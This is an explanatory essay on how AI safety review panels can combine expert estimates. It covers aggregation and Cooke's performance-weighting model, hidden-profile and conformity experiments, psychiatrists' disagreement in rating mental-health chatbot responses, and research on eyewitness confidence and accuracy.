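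Suppose ten reviewers estimate how many attacks get past a safeguard. Eight say 5% and two, who have seen something worrying, say 40%, so the average is 12%. If the true figure is 8%, eight of the reviewers are below the average, like the true figure, and a dominant speaker will probably improve the group's answer. If the true figure is 20%, only the two high estimates are also above the average, and discussion will probably pull the average down towards 5%. The second case is more dangerous for a safety review, and the organiser can't tell which case applies without knowing the true figure.

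The distribution of first estimates can help an organiser predict, before discussion, whether unequal influence will reduce error. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and Becker. They checked whether each task's first estimates followed a symmetrical bell curve or a skewed curve with a long tail of high values. Unequal influence tended to reduce error when the estimates were skewed and increase it when they were not. Their explanation is that a few huge guesses distort an equal average, while a person who becomes influential by chance is unlikely to have made one of those guesses. But they compared influence with a plain average of the first estimates. An organiser who takes the median or geometric mean already limits the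 effect of huge guesses, and may get much of the same benefit without anyone dominating.

### Weighting experts by tested performance

All of these averages count every reviewer equally. An organiser who wants to give better judges more weight cannot safely identify them by seniority or by how confident they sound. Wintle and colleagues report that speciality, years of experience and recommendations from peers typically do not predict how well experts judge under uncertainty. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, explains that the organiser already has the answers to these questions or will soon have them. Scientists used the method to advise on the volcanic eruption in Montserrat that began in 1995, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective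 on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of its type.

In the usual version, experts estimate the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the answer to each question. These three values divide the scale into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers that should fall in band *i* and *sᵢ* is the share that did, the mismatch is *D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*). The organiser multiplies *D* by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 means the results fit the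 pattern closely, and a score near 0 means chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has told the organiser nothing and scores 0. One who answers 10, 20 and 30 scores about 1.2. The model multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The organiser usually sets the cut-off at the value that gives the combined panel its best score. Here is an invented panel with ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05.

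| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 77% |
| Dan | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Eva | 2, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 23% |

Dan gives the narrowest ranges, so weighting the experts by information alone would give him 55% of the total weight. Under the Classical Model, he gets no weight because half of the true answers fell outside his 90% ranges.

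A hit rate of half or less is typical for 90% ranges, so Dan is not an unusually bad expert. Someone whose ranges contain the answer half the time would fail a ten-question test, at the 5% cut-off, more than six times in ten. On that evidence, an organiser should expect most members of an ordinary panel to fail, and should not treat one reviewer's failure as evidence that the others are well calibrated.

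### The dispute over performance weights

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies in which 320 experts answered 369 test questions. Weighting experts by their performance on these questions beat weighting them equally in all but one study. However, the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. A fair test would use the quantities the experts were hired to estimate, but Colson and Cooke acknowledge that this is rarely possible because few of those quantities become known in time.

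Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the test questions and measuring performance on the rest. This is imprecise because an average study has only about eleven questions. If researchers hold back a single question that Dan got badly wrong, his record on the other ten looks better, and he gains weight on the question where he deserves it least. This makes performance weights look worse than they are. If researchers hold back half the questions, they have only five or six left for setting the weights, which makes the weights noisier than they would be in use.

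Several authors have tried versions of this since the Delft University of Technology published a database of studies in 2008. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents cross-validated results from 62 studies as a clear win for performance weights. Cooke compiled the comparison himself and has worked at the institute that published it. The comparison also measures success by calibration and information combined, which the weights are designed to improve. A panel can do better on that measure without its central estimate getting closer to the truth.

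The variance formula shows why equal weights are hard to improve on. With unequal weights *w*, the 1/*n* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared weights. If Carla, Dan and Eva were equally good judges whose scores on ten questions differed only by luck, weights of 77%, 0% and 23% would raise the variance of their average from 0.53*s*² to 0.75*s*², at a correlation of 0.3. Carla has to be a much better judge than the others to justify her weight. Performance weights are therefore most useful when the test is long and the experts differ greatly in skill. With a short test, an organiser might do better to use the results to find and question badly overconfident reviewers, and weight the rest equally.

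### Test questions for AI safety

A useful test question for an AI safety panel has an answer that the organiser knows, or will soon know, and that the reviewers can't look up. It should also require the same knowledge as the panel's actual judgement. Results that a developer has measured but not published would often qualify. Reviewers could estimate how many of 200 known attacks got past a new safeguard, or how many flaws an earlier model found in a piece of software. They could also predict the results of trials like the one with the virus protocols. The developer's own staff may already know some of these results, so an outside organiser would have to check whether they do.

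Ten questions like these would be enough to identify someone like Dan, but a reviewer whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time would usually pass. We also don't know how well a good score would carry over to the judgements that matter most. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters and people who bet on horses can be very well calibrated, and put this down to fairly predictable tasks with constant feedback. A reviewer could get similar practice on safeguard tests, but not on estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because those estimates get no regular feedback.

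The test might do more good by revealing errors that the panel shares. If nearly every reviewer underestimated what the last three models could do, the organiser has evidence of a shared bias that neither averaging nor weighting could remove. The organiser can then ask the panel to account for this bias before judging the next model. Adjusting the estimates automatically would be riskier, because reviewers who know they were too low last time may already have raised theirs.

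## The case against early votes and forced agreement

People who favour discussion and people who favour averaging both want reviewers to write down an answer first. Some critics worry that reviewers who have taken a position will defend it and pay less attention to evidence against it. Others object to making the panel then settle on a single answer, as often happens. They argue that experts sometimes disagree because they hold different standards, and that neither discussion nor averaging can then find the right answer.

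### When the shared facts point the wrong way

A panel is most useful when its members know different things, but this is also when their early opinions can be most misleading. Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether to release a model based on eleven equally important facts, seven favoring delay and four favoring release. All three know the four facts that favor release, but most of the other seven are each known to only one reviewer.

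| | Reasons to delay | Reasons to release |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three reviewers | 1 | 4 |
| Known only to the first | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the second | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the third | 2 | 0 |
| **What each reviewer knows** | **3** | **4** |
| **What the panel knows** | **7** | **4** |

Each reviewer knows four reasons to release and three to delay, so in an early vote they would all wrongly choose release. Averaging their private answers would not help, because each answer is based on the same misleading selection of facts. The reviewers can discover their mistake only by sharing what they know.

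Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The numbers come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Stasser and Titus expected discussion to fail in such cases for two reasons. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when everyone knows it. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. On average, the discussion would then cover about 3.2 of the seven reasons to delay and 3.1 of the four reasons to release.

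The other reason is that people tend to mention facts that support their own view. If reviewers have a 50% chance of mentioning each fact they know that favours release, and a 30% chance for each that favours delay, the discussion covers about 3.5 reasons to release and 2.5 to delay. Even so, a reviewer who added the facts they heard to those they already knew would end up, on average, with 4.2 reasons to delay and 4 to release. For the panel to go badly wrong, its members probably also have to give too little weight to what they hear.

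In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 228 students read about three fictional candidates for student body president. They privately marked their favorite, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group as a whole had all eight.

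Candidate A won in 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of the groups with partial information. Discussion made little difference to what people thought. Where the handouts favoured candidate B, his support rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards, while A's fell from 25% to 20%. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, although most had read them beforehand. Seven groups with partial information chose A, and each happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

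Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave groups of three a similar problem about a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member knew.

The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment had to rely on memory because the experimenters collected the handouts before the discussion. Safety reviewers with test results in front of them might share more, but they would still need a reason to bring up a result that seems to contradict what everyone thinks.

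### Learning what the others prefer

Many meetings begin with each person giving an opinion. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested the effect of this in four experiments with hidden profiles. In three of them, some participants received false information about which option the other members preferred, while the rest were told nothing about the others' preferences. Those who were told nothing were more likely to find the best option. This seems to be because participants who thought they knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the information that came afterwards.

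The British Psychological Society similarly reports that groups which began by sharing their preferences were much worse at exchanging the necessary information and reaching the best decision. Mojzisch told the society that 90% of group discussions start this way.

An early count of opinions can help or harm a group's decision. *The Dark Side of the Vote* (2012), an experiment on majority voting, found that telling people which choices were popular helped when a minority of voters were biased and did harm when a majority were. An organiser seldom knows whether most of a panel is biased.

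These findings are also a problem for the IDEA protocol. In the Great Barrier Reef study, participants saw everyone's estimates before the discussion began. They did not see names, but they could still tell where most of the group stood.

### Writing an answer down

Writing down an answer may make people less willing to change their minds, even if nobody else sees it. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tested this with 101 students in New York. The students had to say which of three lines matched another line, and the right answer was easy to see. Each student made 36 judgements, half with the lines in view and half from memory, after learning what three other people had answered. On two-thirds of the judgements, all three gave the same wrong answer.

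Some students sat face to face with the other three, who were secretly working for the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and saw lights that supposedly showed other participants' answers but that the experimenters controlled. Some wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. The table shows the average number of times students gave the same wrong answer as the others.

| What students wrote first | Behind partitions | Face to face |
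|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| An answer on a pad, wiped after each judgement | 3.9 | not tested |
| An answer on unsigned paper, which nobody collected | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| An answer on signed paper, for the experimenter | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Behind the partitions, writing on unsigned paper cut these errors by about three-quarters, as much as signing the paper and handing it in. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned paper still felt somebody might see it. The wipeable pad, which cut the errors by only a third, is therefore a better test of a purely private record.

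The experimenters also offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Students in these groups sat behind partitions and wrote nothing down. They copied the wrong answer 12.5 times on average, more than twice as often as students without the offer, and about half of them said they felt obliged to the group. Their shared wish to be accurate did not stop them from copying wrong answers, and may have made it harder to disagree.

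These results give some support to recording first-pass judgements, because writing an answer down helped people resist a mistaken majority. But the majority was wrong on every judgement that counted, so the results don't show whether students would also have resisted a majority that was right. A reviewer who has written "5%" might hold on to it just as firmly when a colleague produces a test result that should change it.

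### The value of starting with disagreement

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) offers a reply to this objection, reporting that groups did better when their members disagreed at the start. Stasser and Titus had already looked for this effect by giving members of the same group handouts that favoured different candidates, but did not find it. Of those groups, 12% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups whose handouts all favoured the same candidate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

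Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used people's actual preferences instead. Students read about four pilots applying for an airline job, then privately wrote down whom they would hire. The experimenters used these answers to form groups of three with different mixtures of opinion, and each group had to reach a unanimous decision. The results for 135 groups were as follows.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
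|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Partial information, all preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| Partial information, members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Partial information, members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups whose members disagreed found the right answer more often even when nobody began with it (26% of groups, compared with 7%), although the difference was only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. The members of one group that agreed mentioned no information and chose a candidate after telling each other whom they preferred.

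It did not matter whether one person disagreed with two others or all three disagreed. This suggests that a single dissenter can be enough to make a safety panel look harder at the evidence. However, dissent does not reliably lead to the right answer, since groups in which nobody was right at the start still failed about three times in four.

### Recording or announcing?

On this evidence, most of the harm comes from announcing a judgement. Participants in both candidate experiments recorded their preferences privately in every condition, including those in which most or all of the groups succeeded. Recording a preference therefore did not prevent a good decision. In Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's work, varying what people knew about each other's preferences was enough to change the results.

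Recording probably does some harm. Neither candidate experiment included groups that skipped the private form, so we can't tell whether those groups would have done better. Deutsch and Gerard's results with the wipeable pad suggest that writing has some effect of its own. But it doesn't stop people from revising, since most people in the reef study changed at least one estimate after writing it down. Removing the form might not help much. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* cites findings that people stick to faulty preferences even without any group process, and reviewers will form opinions as they read whether or not anyone asks for them.

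An organiser could collect first answers privately, then circulate the evidence and reasons before showing anyone the figures. In the same work on listing, people were more likely to identify the best and worst options when they had listed and structured all the information about them. Reviewers might therefore fill in a table of test results, with a column for who knew about each one, before discussing what the results mean.

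Hiding the figures could also hide the disagreement that makes groups work harder. The organiser can avoid this by telling the panel that its members disagree and asking for evidence on each side, without revealing how many people hold each view. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. If the private answers all agree, the organiser might ask each reviewer for a fact that the others may not know. The 7% success rate for unanimous groups comes from a task designed to mislead them. When the shared facts support the right answer, a panel that agrees at the start will usually be right.

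### When experts hold different standards

All of these experiments had a best option to find, but some safety judgements may not have one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, based on a study of how language models respond to people in distress. They wrote messages describing problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 responses from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

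Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. These included correctness, empathy, the severity and likelihood of harm, and "boundaries" (how clearly the response explained the AI's limits and when to seek professional help). They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, practising on examples and discussing where they differed. They then rated the responses independently, without knowing which model had written them.

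They agreed poorly on all eight factors. Jafari and colleagues' main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = *V*(responses) / [*V*(responses) + *V*(raters) + *V*(other)]

Here *V*(responses) is the variance due to differences between the responses, *V*(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and *V*(other) is the remaining variance, including inconsistency. A value of 1 would mean the psychiatrists always gave identical scores. By a common convention, values below 0.40 count as poor. The values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening.

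Averaging the scores of *k* raters improves reliability because it divides the two unwanted variances by *k*. The reliability of the average is *k* × ICC / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC]. For three psychiatrists, this gives 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Another 32 psychiatrists from the same population would then produce similar averages, but both groups could still be wrong.

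An ICC can be low even when experts hold similar opinions, because it also falls when the items they rate are much alike. On the two harm factors, each psychiatrist's average score was between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 meant no foreseeable harm or no chance of it. Most responses therefore looked fairly safe to all three psychiatrists, which left little real variation to detect.

Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure, compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

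alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For boundaries, it was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If one psychiatrist always gives 4 and another always gives 2, they differ by two points on every response. Two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would differ only half the time, so alpha would be about −1.

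Something similar happened in the study. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. Random error would not produce such a regular gap.

Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement by the average distance of the three scores for each response from their mean. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 would give 0.44, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 would give 0.67. The abstract reports the widest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, but in the detailed results it was slightly wider for responses about hallucinations. The figures were 0.60 for both hallucinations and suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a five-point scale.

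### The case for preserving disagreement

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was generous to those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether a response would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response stated that it came from an AI, not a professional. For Rater A, it was enough that the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

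Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion would not settle the psychiatrists' disagreement. The psychiatrists had already practised together and understood the scales, so one of them would have to give up a reasonable clinical philosophy to agree. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." If a longer session did bring their scores together, it might only show that they had conformed.

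Averaging scores can also misrepresent the experts' judgements. If Rater A gives a response 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3, which on the study's scale describes a partial disclaimer in a response that is still slightly too directive, though neither psychiatrist judged it that way. A developer who trains a model on such averages adopts a standard that no expert proposed. The choice of standard affects people differently, since frequent disclaimers may discourage someone who has no other support, while a lack of them may lead people to rely on the model too much.

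Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin rating, then reporting ratings separately for each approach. They also suggest treating wide disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour by the model or for human review. An AI developer's safety panel that followed this advice would publish dissenting judgements with the reasons for them, instead of meeting until everyone agrees.

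This is a strong argument for showing disagreement, but three people are too few to establish how much of it comes from philosophy. Each approach had only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate a difference in philosophy from one person being stricter than another. All three trained in the United States. They also rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same response differently a second time. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have given tidier reasons for their scores than the ones they used. Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels.

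The harm ratings also fit the account less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They describe Rater C as seeing the most potential for harm, because Rater C gave the highest harm scores. But a 5 on the published scales means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C would be the most lenient of the three on harm, while being the strictest on empathy and boundaries.

### Asking about facts and values separately

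Another reply is that many of these disagreements combine a factual question with a question about values, and that a panel can answer them separately. The boundaries scale, for example, uses a single score to cover whether the response states its role, whether it recommends professional care and whether it oversteps into diagnosis. Three readers could probably agree on whether a response says that it comes from an AI, but Raters A and C differed on whether it should say so.

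Jafari and colleagues advise developers to check reliability for each factor before deciding how to combine the ratings, using ordinary averages where agreement is good and keeping the ratings separate where it is poor. But low reliability alone doesn't show that a question is about values, because experts also disagree about facts that are hard to know. Raters using the study's scale for the likelihood of harm make something close to a forecast, since a score of 4 means a 1–20% chance that someone acts on the harmful content. The scale's ICC was only 0.161, the second lowest of the eight.

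The psychiatrists may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Rater B said that each of them might imagine a different person receiving the response. Their scores for severity and likelihood also had a correlation of 0.91, so they may have been giving one general impression of risk twice. An organiser could specify the user, the harm and the time period, then ask for a probability. The psychiatrists would probably still disagree, since clinicians predict suicide only slightly better than chance, but they would disagree about what is likely to happen, and averaging makes sense for that kind of disagreement.

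Someone with the authority to do so then needs to decide separately what risk to accept. Reviewers might all estimate a 5% chance that a safeguard fails within a year and still disagree about whether 5% is acceptable. Their views are worth recording, but patients and other people who would bear the risk may have a better claim to be heard. A related problem arose in Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6, where some of the disagreement apparently came from people having different thresholds in mind. Anthropic could have found this out before counting the answers by asking each person to describe the threshold as well as judge the model against it.

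## What eyewitness research shows about first confidence

Recording first answers also preserves how confident each reviewer was before hearing from anyone else. Relying on the most confident reviewers makes sense only if confident people are right more often. The claim that first confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and later confidence a poor one, comes mainly from psychologists who study eyewitnesses. They can check witnesses' accuracy by staging a crime, because they know who did it. In real cases, witnesses often state their confidence several times between the first police lineup and the trial, and DNA tests sometimes show years later who was wrong. These findings concern individuals trying to recognise a face, and they may not apply to panels.

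### The older view

Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) wrote that confidence rarely accounted for more than 5% of the variance in accuracy, or a correlation of about 0.22. They concluded that jurors had no good reason to trust a confident witness more than a hesitant one. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reported that early experiments mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.2.

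American courts gradually adopted this view. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges should stop telling jurors to consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey's standard instructions call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wrongful convictions seemed to confirm the view. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 convictions in the United States. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them, and almost all of those witnesses had sounded sure in court.

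In 1995, Sporer and colleagues found a stronger relationship between confidence and accuracy when they analysed witnesses who picked somebody from a lineup separately from those who said the culprit wasn't there. The correlation averaged 0.41 among witnesses who picked somebody and was noticeably weaker among those who rejected the lineup.

### How a low correlation can hide good calibration

A correlation of 0.41 is modest, but Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, because it also depends on how many people use each level of confidence.

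To see why, score each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With perfect calibration, the covariance between confidence and accuracy equals the variance of confidence. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives:

correlation = standard deviation of confidence / √(share right × share wrong)

Suppose 100 witnesses are perfectly calibrated, each states a confidence of 40%, 70% or 100%, and 70 of them are right. The denominator is then √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.458. The table shows how the correlation changes with the number of witnesses at each confidence level.

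| Say 40% | Say 70% | Say 100% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.65 |

In every row, witnesses who say they are 100% confident are always right, and those who say 40% are right 40% of the time. But in the first row, confidence explains only 4% of the variance in accuracy (0.21 squared), about the level that Smith and colleagues took as evidence against confidence as a guide to accuracy.

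The low figure in that row reflects poor discrimination across the whole group. Ninety witnesses stated the same confidence, so confidence can't separate the 63 of them who were right from the 27 who were wrong. A juror has the narrower question of how often witnesses as confident as this one are right. *Measuring the relationship between eyewitness identification confidence and accuracy*, by Brewer, Lucas and colleagues, makes the general point that the choice of measure affects how strong researchers conclude the relationship is.

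In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between witnesses' confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people they had to identify. But witnesses who were 0–20% confident in their choice were right 26.6% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9% of the time.

### Five conditions for a sound lineup

Wixted and Wells argue that first confidence is a reliable guide when police meet five conditions, which they call "pristine":

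1. The lineup contains only one suspect. The others, usually at least five, are "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent.
2. The suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache, the fillers have moustaches too.
3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup.
4. The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence at the moment of the identification.

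Fillers, the lineup members police know to be innocent, work like the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. A witness who guesses from a fair lineup of one suspect and five fillers has a five-in-six chance of picking a filler, in which case the police know the witness is wrong. If everyone in the lineup is a suspect, any guess leads to an accusation.

### Accuracy at different levels of confidence

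In a typical laboratory study, people watch a staged crime and then see a lineup that includes either the culprit or a similar-looking person in his place. Wixted and Wells reanalysed such studies, counting only the witnesses who picked the suspect, because those who pick a filler don't go on to testify against anyone. Most of the studies had not named an innocent suspect in the lineups without the culprit, so Wixted and Wells estimated how often witnesses would have picked one by dividing the number of mistaken choices in those lineups by the number of people in each lineup.

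This method produces much higher accuracy figures. If 84.9% of 1,000 choices are right, and all 151 mistakes come from six-person lineups without the culprit, only about 25 of those mistakes would fall on the innocent suspect. Accuracy among choices of a suspect is then 849 out of 874, or 97.1%. A juror needs the higher figure because most mistaken choices fall on fillers, who are known to be innocent. The lower figure is better for judging how well witnesses know their own reliability.

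| Evidence | Accuracy at lowest confidence | Accuracy at highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three experiments from the 1995 review | 61.4% | 97.0% |
| Fifteen later experiments | 63.7% | 97.1% |
| Houston police lineups (estimated) | about 50% | about 97% |

The three older experiments had an average correlation of only 0.37. In the fifteen later ones, accuracy was at least 94.2% at the highest confidence, while at the lowest confidence it ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%. Guessing would give about 50% in most of these experiments, because about half of the lineups contained the culprit.

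Wixted and Wells explain the pattern with signal detection theory. Each face in a lineup produces some feeling of familiarity, and a witness reports high confidence only when the feeling is strong. Innocent faces occasionally feel slightly familiar but rarely very familiar. In their illustrative example, 37% of lineups with the culprit lead to a correct choice at high confidence, and 2% of lineups without him lead to a mistaken one. The figures are 13% and 4% at medium confidence, and 13% and 9% at low confidence. With equal numbers of both kinds of lineup, accuracy would be 95% at high confidence, 76% at medium and 59% at low.

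The theory also suggests why a poor view of the crime may reduce the accuracy of confident witnesses less than jurors expect. Witnesses with weak memories feel less familiarity, so fewer of them report high confidence, but those who do can be as accurate as confident witnesses with strong memories. Experimenters have found this pattern when they showed witnesses a face for either 5 or 90 seconds, and when they delayed the lineup by a week or several months. In at least one exception, people made a series of judgements about single faces they had seen from a distance, and accuracy at high confidence fell to around 70% for the longest distances.

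### Evidence from police lineups

Real cases are harder to score because nobody knows for certain whether the suspect was guilty. Researchers can instead count how often witnesses pick fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. In a fair lineup of six, witnesses who were guessing would pick fillers five times as often as the suspect.

In a study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses made 26 identifications of strangers quickly and with complete certainty. They picked the suspect 25 times, and would have done so about four times by guessing. Less certain witnesses who picked someone chose the suspect about 60% of the time.

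A larger study in Houston covered 348 lineups in robbery cases. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. If mistaken witnesses were equally likely to pick any innocent person in a lineup, the 17 filler picks suggest that about three of the 72 suspect picks were also mistaken. That leaves about 69 correct, or 96%, and a formal model gave a similar figure. The estimate depends on the lineups being fair. To check this, the researchers chose 30 lineups at random, gave people who had not seen the crime a description of the suspect, and asked them to guess which person it was. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

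Confidence is much less reliable when the suspect stands out in the lineup. In one experiment with a seven-point scale, the most confident witnesses were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with biased ones. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye, which only the suspect shared in the biased lineups. Highly confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time with biased lineups and 86% with fair ones. Wixted and Wells could not explain why accuracy was lower than in other studies even with fair lineups, and took this as a sign that nobody fully understands what makes confident witnesses accurate.

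### Hesitation as a warning

Wixted and Wells make a stronger claim about low confidence, arguing that a hesitant first identification signals a high risk of error however well the police ran the lineup. A defence lawyer has to show that something went wrong with the procedure to challenge a confident identification, but not to challenge one that the witness was unsure about from the start.

How weak a hesitant identification is as evidence depends on how often police lineups contain the culprit. Wixted and Wells calculated how accuracy changes with this rate, using one experiment's fair lineups. If 35% of lineups contain the culprit, as estimated for Houston, a highly confident choice of the suspect is right about 90% of the time and a hesitant one 63% of the time. If 70% do, even hesitant choices are right about 90% of the time. Low confidence therefore means a greater risk of error than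 high confidence would in the same circumstances, but it doesn't mean that the witness is probably wrong.

Police departments can improve these odds by requiring some evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence to do so.

The cases that reach a jury also aren't typical of all identifications. Suppose 10,000 witnesses identify suspects with high confidence and 2% of the witnesses are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty suspects plead guilty, juries will see 200 innocent defendants and 294 guilty ones. About 40% of the defendants at trial would then be innocent, although 98% of the witnesses were right. Wixted and Wells chose these assumptions for simplicity, and with other assumptions they get 96% accuracy at trial. Still, an accuracy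 rate measured on one set of cases may not hold for another.

### How feedback changes confidence

After identifying someone, a witness may hear the officer say, "Good, you identified the suspect." Wells and Bradfield studied such remarks in 1998, and Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined the results of later experiments in 2014. A confirming remark raised witnesses' confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, the average mistaken witness who heard the remark would be more confident than about 84% of mistaken witnesses who heard none.

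The effect is smaller when the identification is correct. Suppose accurate witnesses start with an average confidence of 80% and mistaken ones with 50%. If a remark adds 5 points to the first group and 20 to the second, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, and confidence becomes less useful for telling who is right.

Feedback also changes what people remember. The experimenters asked witnesses how confident they had been when they made the identification, before the remark. Witnesses who had received feedback remembered being more confident than they had been, and also remembered having a better view and paying closer attention. Most said the remark had not influenced their answer about confidence, but they were influenced as much as those who said it had.

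An officer can raise a witness's confidence without meaning to. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, lineup administrators had to follow a neutral script. The experimenters led some of them to believe that a particular person in the lineup was the culprit, although the culprit was never present. Witnesses who chose that person reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation. All of the administrators believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

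A witness's confidence can also rise from preparing for cross-examination, seeing the suspect again or hearing that another witness chose the same person.

### The case of Ronald Cotton

In 1985, a jury convicted Ronald Cotton of rape, largely because the victim, Jennifer Thompson, confidently identified him in court. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

Thompson had been much less certain at the start. When police first showed her photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." Every photograph was of a suspect, so the police would not have recognised any choice as a mistake. They then encouraged her, and her confidence grew. They later showed her a live lineup in which Cotton was the only suspect. The real attacker, Bobby Poole, was not in either lineup.

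In 2000, after DNA evidence had cleared Cotton, Thompson wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" in her first identification. She no longer had any reason to defend it, but asking her about it then still could not have recovered her original doubt. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Initial eyewitness confidence reliably predicts eyewitness identification accuracy*, argue that paying attention to first confidence could protect innocent defendants better than any other reform researchers have proposed for eyewitness identification.

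### What the critics dispute

Both sides in the current dispute agree that a witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy, and that early hesitation is a sign the identification may be wrong. They disagree about how far to trust a witness in a real case who was highly confident from the start.

One objection is that police often fail to meet the five conditions. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, examined a 2011 survey of 619 American police agencies. About 84% warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent, and 69% allowed only one suspect in each photo lineup. Police recorded witnesses' confidence about 76% of the time, but only about 31% of photo lineups used an officer who did not know who the suspect was.

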